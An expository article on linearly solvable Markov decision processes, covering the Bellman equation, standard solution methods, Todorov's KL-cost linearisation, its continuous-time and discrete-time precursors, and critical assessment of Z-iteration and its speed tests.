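# Linearly solvable Markov decision processes and the limits of exact control

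## Markov decision processes and the max operator

A linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP) is a control problem in which an agent chooses the probabilities of its next state and is penalized for departing from a default behaviour. It is a special kind of Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. Engineers, economists and computer scientists use MDPs for problems such as routing internet packets, replacing worn engines and playing backgammon. Nearly every method for solving an MDP has to handle the choice of the best action, an awkward operation that enters the equations as a maximum or a minimum. In an LMDP, a formula gives the best choice, leaving a linear equation to solve. How useful this is depends on how much difficulty the choice causes in an ordinary MDP.

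### States, actions and the cost still to come

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and costs. At each step the agent is in some state x and takes an action u. The action incurs a cost ℓ(x,u), and the next state x' follows with probability p(x'|x,u). "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

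In one common version, the process stops at a terminal state, such as a goal, and the agent looks for the policy that minimizes the expected total cost up to that point. In another, the process runs forever, and a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, to keep the total finite.

A traveller at home wants to cross a river. Walking round by the bridge costs 5 and always reaches the far bank. Walking to the ferry dock costs 1. At the dock, each attempt to board costs 1 and succeeds half the time; after a failure the traveller is still at the dock and tries again. There are three states (home, dock, far bank), and the only decision is at home, between the bridge and the dock.

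The central quantity is the cost-to-go v(x), the expected total cost from state x under the best possible behaviour. At the far bank it is 0. At the dock it satisfies v(dock) = 1 + ½ v(dock), so v(dock) = 2. At home the traveller compares 5 for the bridge with 1 + 2 for the ferry, and v(home) = 3. The general rule behind this arithmetic is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who set it out in the 1950s:

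v(x) = min over u of [ ℓ(x,u) + Σ p(x'|x,u) v(x') ],

where the sum runs over all next states x'. The cost-to-go compresses the whole future into one number per state. An agent that knows v can therefore act greedily, looking one step ahead, and still act optimally in the long run.

Much of the literature, especially in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from trial and error), uses rewards instead of costs and writes a max where the equation above has a min. The two forms are equivalent because a reward is a negative cost, the value is V(x) = -v(x), and the largest of several negated numbers is the negation of the smallest. The text below uses costs, and its claims about the min also hold for the max.

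### What the minimum does to the equation

When the policy is fixed, the min disappears and each state gives one linear equation in the unknown costs. With N states, there are N equations in N unknowns, which standard numerical libraries can solve.

The min breaks this linearity. Suppose a boarding attempt costs c instead of 1. The dock then has cost-to-go 2c, and v(home) is the smaller of 5 and 1 + 2c, which is 3 at c = 1 and 5 at c = 3. If the relation were linear, v(home) would be 4 at c = 2, but it is 5. It rises with c until the bridge becomes the better route, then stays constant. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the general equation as piecewise linear, with one piece for each assignment of best actions to states and a kink wherever the best action switches. The piece that contains the solution is not known in advance, and with M actions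 in each of N states there can be M^N pieces.

Emanuel Todorov, whose work introduced the LMDP, also complained in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) that the Bellman equation defines v only as "the solution to an unsolved optimization problem".

*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; originally 1995) shows that linear programming solves any finite MDP in polynomial time, though too slowly to be of much practical use. It also reports a result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on which MDPs can be solved efficiently in parallel. Fast parallel algorithms exist when every action has a certain outcome. They also exist when there is chance but no choice, because the problem is then a linear system. With both choice and chance, the problem is P-complete, so an efficient parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem solvable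 in polynomial time, which few people expect. Removing the min while keeping the randomness therefore turns a P-complete problem into one that parallelises well.

### Three ways to solve it

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeated substitution. It starts with any guess for v, evaluates the right-hand side for every state, and uses the result as the next guess. For the traveller, successive sweeps from an initial guess of zero everywhere give the dock values of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and home values of 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.75, converging to 2 and 3. Each sweep sums over every possible next state for every action in every state, which takes about MN² multiplications, or far fewer when each action can lead to only a handful of states.

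With discounting, each sweep multiplies the worst error over all states by at most γ, so the guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. Rawat's figures for cutting the error a hundredfold are 44 sweeps at γ = 0.90, 90 at 0.95 and 459 at 0.99.

Policy iteration instead starts with a policy, solves the N linear equations for its costs, and switches the action in each state where another would do better against those costs. It repeats these two steps until no switch helps. Suppose the traveller begins with the bridge, which gives costs of 5 at home and 2 at the dock. The ferry would cost 1 + 2 = 3 from home, so the policy switches to it. A second solve gives 3, no other action improves on that, and the algorithm stops. Littman and colleagues count about N³ steps for the solve and MN² for the improvement. In practice, according to Rawat, policy iteration needs only about five to ten rounds, whatever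 the discount, because it amounts to Newton's method. Each linear solve replaces the kinked equation with the straight piece that touches it at the current guess.

Policy iteration can take fewer rounds than value iteration and still require more computation. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and every state reachable from every other, a sweep of value iteration takes about 10 million multiplications, so 459 sweeps take 4.6 billion. Each round of policy iteration includes a linear solve, which takes on the order of a billion, so five to ten rounds take between 5 and 10 billion. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the computation per round of policy iteration can be prohibitive, which is the usual reason for preferring value iteration on large problems.

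In 1995 Littman and colleagues did not know whether policy iteration could need exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Rawat reports that in 2010 Fearnley constructed examples that need exponentially many rounds when the discount may vary with the size of the problem, and that in 2011 Ye proved a polynomial bound for a fixed discount.

Both algorithms require the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, does without them. It keeps a table of Q(x,u), the expected cost of taking action u in state x and behaving optimally afterwards, and adjusts one entry after each observed step. If the agent takes u in x, pays ℓ and lands in x', the update is

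Q(x,u) ← Q(x,u) + α [ ℓ + min over u' of Q(x',u') - Q(x,u) ],

with a small step size α and, in discounted problems, a γ in front of the min. The work per update is tiny: one scan over the M actions available in x' and one change to the table. The estimates converge to the right values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The price is data. On an engine-replacement problem with just two states, Rawat ran Q-learning for 50,000 steps and still found an average worst-state error of about 0.02, on values of 5.34 and 4.31. Value iteration, given the model, would pass that accuracy in a modest number of sweeps.

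The min also introduces bias here, because it now acts on noisy estimates. If two actions both truly cost 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability, the smaller estimate averages 9.5. The learner therefore systematically underestimates future costs.

### A price on control and a smoother maximum

Two pieces of mathematics make it possible to solve the min by formula. One is a way to measure how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions u and p over next states is

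KL(u‖p) = Σ u(x') log [ u(x') / p(x') ],

the average, under u, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. It is zero when u and p agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if u gives any weight to an outcome that p rules out, so an agent that pays this price can never do what the default could not have done by chance. It is also lopsided: exchanging u and p generally changes the answer.

Todorov gives the example of a coin toss in which heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The coin is fair by default, and the agent can bias it at a control cost equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time reduces the expected outcome cost to 0, but the control cost is log 2, or about 0.69, which is more than the cost of leaving the coin fair. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when heads comes up 27% of the time, so the optimal action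 biases the coin only partly and leaves the outcome random.

The other piece is log-sum-exp, a smooth stand-in for the maximum. For numbers a₁ to a_M and a temperature λ > 0 it is

λ log [ exp(a₁/λ) + … + exp(a_M/λ) ].

Exponentiating makes the largest number dominate the sum, and the logarithm undoes the exponential. The result is never below the true maximum and, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), never more than λ log M above it, where M is the number of values. For the traveller's two routes, which cost 3 and 5, log-sum-exp gives 5.63 at λ = 2 and 5.009 at λ = 0.5. As λ goes to zero, it approaches the ordinary maximum, which has a kink where the two values are equal. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) shows that no other approximation can be much more accurate for the same degree of smoothness, so a gap of about λ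 log M is close to unavoidable.

For costs, flipping the signs gives a soft minimum. If each exponential is also weighted by its default probability, the soft minimum lies between the true minimum and the average under those probabilities. With equal weights on 3 and 5, it is 3.76 at λ = 2 and 3.34 at λ = 0.5. In Todorov's coin example, the optimal total of 0.38 is the soft minimum of 0 and 1 at λ = 1, with a weight of one half on each. Minimising an expected cost plus a KL penalty produces a log-sum-exp, and the LMDP relies on this result.

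In double-precision arithmetic, exp(1000) is too large to store and exp(-1000) rounds to zero. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest exponent from all the exponents before exponentiating, then add it back after taking the logarithm. This works as long as the result can stay in logarithmic form.

### When the table is too big

Everything so far assumes one stored number for each state, or for each state and action. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so one sweep at a million updates a second would take about three million years. The usual solution is function approximation, which represents v or Q with a limited number of parameters. The simplest form is a weighted sum of chosen features of the state, and the most common today is a neural network. Each update changes the parameters, which changes the estimates for many states at once, including states the agent has never visited.

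Exactness is lost when v is approximated. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is then usually a function that the chosen parameters cannot represent, so each update also needs a fit, and the fitting errors can compound. Rawat finds no global convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning outside the tabular setting. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) note that two runs of the same algorithm can produce dramatically different policies, and suspect that function approximation causes many such failures.

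The term "linear MDP", from the theory of function approximation, is easily confused with "LMDP". *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) defines a linear MDP as an ordinary MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of state and action, so its Bellman equation keeps the max. An LMDP needs no features. Its optimality equation is itself linear, and *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) contrasts it with the ordinary Bellman equation on this point.

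Todorov estimated that solving an LMDP takes one linear solve, equivalent to half a step of policy iteration, and called the restrictions on the problem a "modest price". The saving is clear for a table of a few thousand states, but policy iteration was already fast at that size. Whether it matters more widely depends on which other problems have a maximization with a known closed-form solution, and on how much of the saving remains when a problem meets the restrictions only approximately or has too many states for a table.

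## How the Bellman equation was made linear, 1982 to 2009

The change of variable behind the LMDP predates it and entered control theory through continuous-time problems, where the state is a set of real numbers, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, that drift and jitter at every instant. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, traces it to Schrödinger's work in quantum mechanics, and its first use in control to a 1978 paper by Wendell Fleming. In 1982, Fleming and Sanjoy Mitter published a paper on optimal control and nonlinear filtering (estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements). Todorov credits that paper and Kappen's with the continuous-time equations that the LMDP builds on.

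### The logarithm in continuous time

One state variable x is enough to show how it works. Over a short time dt, x moves by (b + u)dt plus random noise of variance ν dt. Here b is the drift that the system has anyway and u is the push that the controller adds. The controller pays a state cost q and an effort cost ½Ru² per unit of time, and a final cost when time runs out. The continuous counterpart of the Bellman equation is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation,

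-∂v/∂t = min over u of [ q + ½Ru² + (b + u)v' + ½νv'' ],

where v' and v'' are the first and second derivatives of the cost-to-go with respect to x. The term with v'' accounts for the noise.

The minimum causes no trouble here. The bracket is a parabola in u with its lowest point at u = -v'/R, and putting that value back leaves

-∂v/∂t = q + bv' - v'²/(2R) + ½νv''.

The trouble is the square of v', which makes the equation nonlinear. Now substitute v = -λ log z, with λ a positive constant still to be chosen. The derivatives become

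v' = -λz'/z and v'' = -λz''/z + λ(z'/z)².

The second derivative has produced a square of its own. The two squares enter the equation with coefficients -λ²/(2R) and +½νλ, and they cancel exactly when λ = νR. Multiplying what remains by z/λ gives

∂z/∂t = (q/λ)z - bz' - ½νz'',

which is linear in z. Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, does the same calculation with many state variables. The squares then cancel only if the noise and the controls act in the same directions, with control cheap where noise is large. That condition excludes a good many practical problems. The drift b and the state cost q, on the other hand, can be as complicated as one likes.

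Several later works, including *Deterministic particle flows for constraining stochastic nonlinear systems* (2021), call the substitution the logarithmic Hopf–Cole transformation. It is still in use. For example, *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) starts from the same linear equation.

The constant λ plays the part of a temperature, and Kappen shows what it does with a particle that must pass through one of two very narrow slits, at positions +1 and -1, a time T from now. The cost-to-go is then a soft minimum of the costs of reaching either slit, and the best push is

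u = [ tanh(x/(νT)) - x ] / T.

If ν = 1 and the particle is at x = 0.5, it is closer to the slit at +1. With T = 2 time units left before it reaches the slits, the optimal control is -0.13, which pushes it back towards the middle. With T = 0.5, the optimal control is +0.52, towards the nearer slit. Without noise, the particle would head for the nearer slit from the start. Noise makes early effort partly wasteful, because random drift may carry the particle to either slit without any control, so the optimal controller delays the choice until T falls to about 1/ν.

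### The discrete problem

In discrete problems the minimum itself is the obstacle. Actions are usually symbols such as "left" and "right", and nobody can differentiate with respect to a symbol. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), got round this by letting the agent choose the next-state probabilities u(x'|x) directly. These are real numbers, so calculus applies. The cost of a step is

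ℓ(x,u) = q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ),

where p(x'|x) is the passive dynamics, the next-state probabilities when the agent exerts no control. The KL price keeps the agent to transitions that p allows, so it cannot jump straight to the goal. The derivation below sets the temperature λ to 1 and follows the version in Todorov's supplement to the 2009 paper.

Start from the Bellman equation. Both the KL price and the expected cost-to-go are averages under u, so they fit under one sum:

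v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x'|x) [ log( u(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ) + v(x') ].

Define the desirability z(x) = exp(-v(x)), which is large where the remaining cost is small. Then v(x') = -log z(x'), and the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x'|x) log( u(x'|x) / [ p(x'|x) z(x') ] ).

This looks like a KL divergence between u and the product p·z. It is not quite one, because p·z does not sum to 1 over the next states. Its sum is

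G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x'),

the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing p·z by G[z](x) turns it into a proper probability distribution, and the correction comes out of the sum as -log G[z](x), since G[z](x) does not depend on x' and u sums to 1:

v(x) = q(x) - log G[z](x) + min over u of KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) z(·) / G[z](x) ).

Only the last term contains u, and its minimum is zero, which a single choice attains by making the two distributions equal:

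u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x).

This is the optimal control law. It takes the passive probabilities, multiplies each by the desirability of where it leads, and rescales them to sum to 1. Putting it back leaves v(x) = q(x) - log G[z](x). Changing the sign and exponentiating both sides gives the linear Bellman equation,

z(x) = exp(-q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

With the states numbered 1 to N, this becomes z = Mz, where M is the matrix P of passive probabilities with each row x multiplied by exp(-q(x)). For a general temperature λ, the cost of a step is q + λKL. Dividing every cost by λ reduces the problem to the case just solved, with z = exp(-v/λ) and exp(-q/λ) in place of exp(-q).

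In this derivation the agent still optimises at every state, over every distribution that the passive dynamics allow, and -log G[z](x) is the exact value of that optimum. This value is also the soft minimum of the previous section, weighted by the passive probabilities, so v(x) = q(x) - log Σ p(x'|x) exp(-v(x')) is a soft Bellman equation. The minimum is soft because the problem penalises control. The equation is an approximation only if the intended problem has no such penalty.

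In his 2006 paper, Todorov derives the same law differently. He writes the controlled probabilities as p(x'|x) times the exponential of a control variable and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep their sum at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives a single solution, and the positive second derivative confirms that it is a minimum. The control variable can be read as a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a payment of log(u/p) for every possible next state, then pays the one for the state that occurs. A negative payment is income. The KL price is the expected payment.

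### Three states and a goal

Consider a corridor of states 1, 2 and 3 with a goal at the right-hand end. The passive dynamics move left or right with probability ½ each, except that in state 1 a move to the left means staying put. Each step taken from a state other than the goal costs q = 1, the goal costs nothing, and λ = 1. Since exp(-1) = 1/e, the linear Bellman equation at the three states is

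2e·z(1) = z(1) + z(2)
2e·z(2) = z(1) + z(3)
2e·z(3) = z(2) + 1,

where the 1 in the last line is the desirability of the goal. The number 2e is about 5.44. The first line then gives z(2) = 4.44 z(1), the second gives z(3) = 23.1 z(1), and the third gives 1 = 121.3 z(1). So z(1) = 0.0082, and the rest follows by substitution.

| State | Desirability z | Cost-to-go v | Probability of moving right | Expected cost without control |
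|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0082 | 4.80 | 0.82 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.0366 | 3.31 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1907 | 1.66 | 0.96 | 6 |
| Goal | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The calculation finds the optimal policy without comparing actions. At state 3, leaving the coin-flip unchanged would cost 1 for the step plus half of v(2), or 2.65 in total. Always moving right would cost 1 for the step plus a KL cost of log 2, or 1.69. The optimal policy moves right with probability 0.96, for a total cost of 1.66, the lowest possible.

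The agent exerts less control in state 1, because staying there loses one step while a wrong move from state 2 or state 3 loses two. In state 1 it incurs a penalty of 0.49 if the next state is 2 and receives a reward of 1 if the state does not change, for an average penalty of 0.22.

The ordinary shortest path from state 1 has length 3, well below 4.80. The gap is due to the penalty on control, and it shrinks as the temperature λ falls. v(1) is 4.00 at λ = 0.5 and 3.21 at λ = 0.1.

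### Whether a solution exists, and what it costs

An equation of the form z = Mz always has the useless solution z = 0, so it matters that the goal fixes the scale. With z known at the goal states, the unknown entries satisfy

(I - T) z = b,

where T is the block of M that links non-goal states to one another, and b collects the contributions from the goals. Todorov's 2006 paper assumes that the passive dynamics can reach a goal from every state and that q is never negative. The passive process then leaks probability into the goals, and the factors exp(-q) can only shrink the rows further. Every eigenvalue of T is therefore smaller than 1 in size, I - T has an inverse, and there is exactly one solution. The inverse equals I + T + T² + …, a sum with no negative entries, so z is positive everywhere and its logarithm exists. In the corridor the largest eigenvalue of T is 0.33, which means that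 simply multiplying a guess by M over and over cuts the error to about a third each time.

The 2009 paper says that q can be an arbitrary function, but in this form of the problem some choices of q give no valid solution. If each step in the corridor earned 1 instead of costing 1, the three equations would still have a solution, but z(1) would be -1.63, which is not the exponential of any real number. The control problem would then have no finite answer, because the agent would avoid the goal and collect rewards forever. In the corridor, the solution stays valid as long as a step earns less than about 0.10, which is the cost per step of staying away from the goal indefinitely.

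The claim that all this takes half a step of policy iteration is based on the number of linear solves. Policy iteration needs a solve and an improvement in every round, while an LMDP needs only one solve, after which the formula for u* gives the optimal policy. In the corridor, policy iteration that starts from the passive dynamics gets v(1) = 12 from its first solve, 4.88 from its second and 4.80 from its third, while the linear Bellman equation gives 4.80 in one solve.

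On a large problem, an LMDP reduces the work by a factor roughly equal to the number of rounds, and the formula also removes the need to scan over actions. But this comparison is with an ordinary MDP of the same size, and it leaves out the work of converting one into the other. Todorov's speed tests measure the saving more directly.

### Four ways of adding up the cost

The corridor is a first-exit problem, in which costs accumulate until the process reaches a goal. Todorov also treats the other standard ways of adding up costs. The same steps work for each, with a different quantity in place of v(x'). In the table, L[z] is bz' + ½νz'', the average rate at which z changes along an uncontrolled path in continuous time.

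| Problem | Discrete time | Continuous time | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit (stop at a goal) | z = Mz, with z fixed at the goals | qz = L[z] | Yes |
| Finite horizon (stop at a set time) | z at time t = M times z at time t+1 | qz = L[z] + ∂z/∂t | Yes |
| Average cost per step, c | exp(-c) z = Mz | (q - c)z = L[z] | Yes, as an eigenvalue problem |
| Discounted, factor γ or rate r | z = M(z^γ) | qz = L[z] - r z log z | No |

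The finite-horizon form is the easiest because there is no system of equations to solve. The final cost gives z at the last step, and each multiplication by M gives z one step earlier. The costs and the passive dynamics may change from step to step.

In the average-cost form the process runs forever, and the agent minimises its mean cost per step. The matrix M determines both unknowns, c and z, since exp(-c) is its largest eigenvalue and z is the matching eigenvector. As Neu and Gómez (2017) note in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees one positive eigenvector, unique up to scaling, if the passive dynamics can get from any state to any other and do not run in a fixed cycle. Multiplying z by a constant only adds a constant to v, so u* stays the same.

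Tossing Todorov's coin from the previous section forever gives a two-state example. The row of M for tails, which costs nothing, is (½, ½), and the row for heads, which costs 1, is (½, ½) divided by e. The largest eigenvalue is 0.684, so the optimal average cost is -log 0.684 = 0.38 per toss, the same as for a single toss. The eigenvector again gives heads a probability of 27%.

*Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) uses the method to swing up a pendulum. It divides angle and speed into a 50-by-50 grid, estimates the passive dynamics from simulations of the pendulum moving freely, and penalizes the squared angle from upright plus a tenth of the squared speed. Repeated multiplication gives the eigenvector. In 50 simulations, the resulting control law swings the pendulum up and holds it at its unstable upright position.

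Physicists encountered the same eigenvalue problem long before. For a certain class of quantum systems, the equation for the lowest-energy state has the form of the linear Bellman equation, with the wavefunction in place of z. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Gispen and Lamacraft, 2020) reverses the derivation, taking the logarithm of the wavefunction to produce a control problem that reinforcement learning can address.

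Discounting makes the final equation nonlinear. The agent now weighs γv(x') instead of v(x'), and exp(-γv) is z raised to the power γ. The derivation is otherwise the same, and the optimal law is still explicit, with z^γ in place of z. The final equation becomes z = M(z^γ). With γ = 0.9, for example, doubling every z on the right multiplies the left by 1.87. A single linear solve or eigenvector computation no longer gives the solution, so it must be found by iteration. Todorov reported in 2006 that repeated substitution still converged quickly. This is because each pass multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ, just as in ordinary value iteration. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, v settles at 4.12, 3.06 and 1.63. The advantage of the LMDP in this case is that each sweep takes less computation, because there is no scan over actions.

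### From steps back to continuous time

Of the eight equations in the table, Todorov describes the continuous-time versions of first exit and finite horizon as already known and claims the other six as new. The two columns belong to one theory. When a continuous process is observed every h units of time, its passive dynamics over one step are approximately Gaussian with variance νh, and a control u shifts the mean by uh. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, or hu²/(2ν) here. With λ = 1, and so R = 1/ν, this equals the effort cost ½Ru² over a time h. The quadratic cost that engineers had long used is therefore the KL cost for very short steps.

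The linear equation carries over too. For steps of length h it says z(x) = exp(-hq(x)) times the average of z at the next state, and a little rearrangement gives

[ (exp(hq(x)) - 1) / h ] z(x) = [ average of z(x') - z(x) ] / h.

As h shrinks, the equation tends to q(x)z(x) = L[z](x), the continuous first-exit equation. The supplement assumes without proof that z converges fast enough as h shrinks for the last step to be valid.

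The discrete agent can reshape the next-state distribution in any way, while the continuous agent can only shift a bell curve. This difference stops mattering as the time step shrinks, because multiplying a narrow bell curve by a smooth function z then does little except shift it, and the shift is exactly the optimal push.

### Whether the discrete result had precursors

The 2009 paper states: "In discrete domains our work has no precursors." It also calls the LMDP the first general class of MDPs in which a formula gives the optimal actions once the costs-to-go are known. The paper does not cite Miroslav Kárný, a control theorist at the Czech Academy of Sciences.

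In *Towards fully probabilistic control design* (1996), Kárný proposed fully probabilistic design, in which the designer specifies an ideal joint probability distribution for the states and control inputs, and the controller minimizes the KL divergence between the actual and ideal distributions. According to a published review of the paper, its equations are simpler than those of general dynamic programming. *Fully probabilistic control design for Markov chains* (Novakova and Karny, 1997) extended the method to discrete states. Šindelář, Vajda and Kárný (2008) write in *Stochastic control optimal in the Kullback sense* that the 1996 paper already contained the explicit solution for Markovian systems.

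Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, print the formulas in a general setting that includes states the controller cannot observe. When it can observe them, the optimal probability of action a in state x is

u*(a|x) = u₀(a|x) exp(-ω(a,x)) / w(x),

where u₀ is the ideal policy and w(x) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. The similarity to Todorov's law is plain, and -log w(x) is the cost-to-go. A closed-form minimum from a KL cost, in discrete time, was therefore in print ten years before the LMDP, and Todorov's claim to the first such formula looks too strong.

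The linear equation is another matter. The exponent in Kárný's formula is

ω(a,x) = KL( f(·|x,a) ‖ f₀(·|x,a) ) - Σ f(x'|x,a) log w(x'),

where f gives the system's actual response to the action and f₀ the ideal one. Here the logarithm sits inside the average over next states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with w = 0.2 or one with w = 0.8. Averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives 0.4, the geometric mean, where a linear equation would need the ordinary mean, 0.5. So the recursion for w is not linear in general. If every action has a certain outcome, the average has only one term, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and w does satisfy a linear equation. Kárný and Guy do not remark on this. They describe what remains after the explicit minimisation as "simpler, but still very hard, multivariate integration".

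Todorov made the Bellman equation linear by letting the agent set the next-state probabilities directly, so that no randomness outside its control affects the next state. Kárný's controller chooses an action but does not control the system's random response, so its equations stay nonlinear. Engineers more often face this second situation. The 2022 survey with the pendulum swing-up example identifies Todorov's assumption as the difference between the two approaches, and it traces KL control back to Todorov and Kappen. On this evidence, the explicit optimal law had a precursor in discrete time, but the linear Bellman equation did not.

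## Exact solutions in tables, 2006 to 2009

In 2006 Todorov also proposed a simpler way to find the desirability z than solving the linear system directly. The method, which he later named Z-iteration, starts with z = 1 in every state and repeatedly replaces z with Mz. The entry for the goal stays at 1 because the process never leaves the goal and the state cost there is zero.

In the three-state corridor, the cost-to-go of state 1 is 1, 2, 3, 3.81, 4.35 and 4.63 after the first six sweeps, and it converges to 4.80.

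### How fast Z-iteration converges

In the long run, each sweep multiplies the error in z by the largest eigenvalue of T, the non-goal block of M. This factor is small when state costs are large or when the passive dynamics tend to reach a goal quickly. It never exceeds exp(-q), where q is the smallest cost of any non-goal state, because no row of T sums to more than exp(-q).

Todorov concluded from this that convergence does not depend on the size of the problem, and that the running time therefore grows only with the number of non-zero transition probabilities. Simulations on randomly generated problems supported his conclusion.

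The conclusion holds for the absolute error in z, but the agent needs relative accuracy, because the optimal law depends on ratios between neighbouring values of z and v is the negative logarithm of z. In a long corridor with a cost of 1 per step, z falls by a factor of about 5.2 and v rises by 1.66 with each step away from the goal, so v is about 166 at a state 100 steps away. Z-iteration carries information one state per sweep, so for the first 100 sweeps its estimate of v at that state equals the number of sweeps completed.

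After 24 sweeps no entry of z changes by more than 10⁻¹⁰, so a program that tests convergence by the change in z would probably stop. The computed v at that state is then 24 instead of 166, and because z is still equal on both sides of it, the computed policy there is a random walk. Computing v to within 0.01 takes about 170 sweeps. The number of sweeps therefore grows with the distance to the goal. This is unlikely to show up in random problems, because random transitions usually leave every state within a few steps of every other.

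### Shortest paths on a map of the internet

The first application was finding the shortest path from every node of a graph to a destination. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the links. The state cost is ρ per step at every node except the destination, where it is zero. As ρ grows, the cost-to-go from a node divided by ρ tends to the number of steps on the shortest path from that node.

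No route takes fewer than s steps, so v is at least ρs. The agent can follow one shortest path with certainty, which costs ρ plus the logarithm of the number of links at each node it leaves. So v/ρ is at least s, and exceeds it by at most the sum of those logarithms divided by ρ. Once ρ is larger than the sum, rounding v/ρ down to a whole number gives s. Raising ρ has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the corridor's 3.21 at λ = 0.1 is also its v/ρ at ρ = 10, which rounds down to the correct 3.

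Todorov tested this method on a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. True distances to the chosen destination ranged from 1 to 15. At ρ = 40 every error was between 0 and 1, so rounding down recovered all the distances, in about a fifth of the time dynamic programming took. He then solved the problem 500 times at each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, with one to five random destinations each time. Small values of ρ gave some wrong distances and large values caused numerical failures, but a comfortable range in between avoided both problems.

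The fivefold speed gain was over a slower method than the problem required. In 2006 Todorov compared the linear running time of eigenvalue methods with n log n for Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual method for shortest paths. In 2009 he suspected that dedicated shortest-path algorithms would be slower than linear solvers, though he had not run a thorough comparison. Dijkstra's algorithm is meant for links of unequal length. When every link counts as one step, breadth-first search finds all the distances in linear time. It starts at the destination, marks its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. It is exact and needs no ρ. On the router map it examines each link twice, for a total of about 1.2 million examinations. A single sweep of Z-iteration needs about as many multiplications, and reaching a router 15 steps away takes at least 15 sweeps.

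### When the desirability rounds to zero

A large ρ can also make exp(-v) too small for double precision, which rounds it to zero once v passes about 745. On the router map, where distances reach 15, this starts when ρ is a little under 50, and at ρ = 70 it affects routers 11 or more steps away. In the 2006 paper, Todorov solved a small grid with distances up to 14 at ρ = 50. There v reaches at most about 730, just inside the limit.

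Underflow destroys the policy as well as the value, because the optimal law divides zero by zero when z is zero at every possible next state. Setting z at the goal to a huge number instead of 1 only about doubles the usable range. In single precision, z underflows to zero once the cost-to-go exceeds about 104. In the corridor with a cost of 1 per step, this happens about 63 steps from the goal, compared with about 450 in double precision.

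For shortest paths, ρ has to be large enough for the rounding to work but small enough to avoid underflow. At s steps from the destination in a corridor, the rounding requires ρ > s log 2, and avoiding underflow requires s(ρ + log 2) < 745. Both conditions can hold only up to s = 32. The router map was favourable because the internet has so many links that every router was close to the destination.

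### A car on a hill

The second speed test was a standard control problem. A car moves along a curved road, and the controller chooses its acceleration to park it at a given spot with little speed, with penalties for time and effort. Random pushes act on the velocity, as the controls do, so the problem satisfies the condition from the continuous theory without adjustment.

Todorov divided position and velocity into a 101-by-101 grid of 10,201 states. For the ordinary MDP, he also divided acceleration into 101 values. Value iteration, policy iteration and Z-iteration all found control laws that performed equally well, but Z-iteration needed about a tenth as many updates as policy iteration and a hundredth as many as value iteration.

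Todorov counted each multiplication of the value table by a matrix as one update and left out the work of finding minima, which favours the ordinary methods. Each action leads to at most 18 grid points, so scanning all 101 actions takes about 1,800 multiplications per state, compared with 18 for Z-iteration. He also tuned policy iteration by hand, cutting off each policy evaluation after 20 inner steps. With a direct linear solver, policy iteration took 10 rounds, while the LMDP needs one solve.

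This is the fairest of the speed tests, and the tenfold gain over policy iteration is about what we would expect from the number of linear solves, but the problem is small. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) write in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that LMDPs easily handle millions of discrete states. With 101 points per variable, three variables already require about a million states, and a robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, counting angles and speeds.

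### Turning an ordinary problem into an LMDP

Most MDPs come with a list of actions, not with passive dynamics and a KL price. Todorov's embedding looks for an LMDP that charges the same amount for the same moves. It works on one state at a time. Suppose action a costs ℓ(a) and leads to x' with probability p_a(x'). The unknowns are a state cost q and passive probabilities p such that

q + KL(p_a ‖ p) = ℓ(a) for every action a.

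Write c(x') = q - log p(x'). Because the probabilities p_a sum to 1, the condition becomes

Σ p_a(x') c(x') = ℓ(a) - Σ p_a(x') log p_a(x').

The right-hand side is known, so this is a linear system with one equation per action and one unknown per possible next state. The passive probabilities p(x') = exp(q - c(x')) must sum to 1, so q = -log Σ exp(-c(x')). After solving the LMDP, the method replaces the optimal law in each state with the listed action whose probabilities are closest to it.

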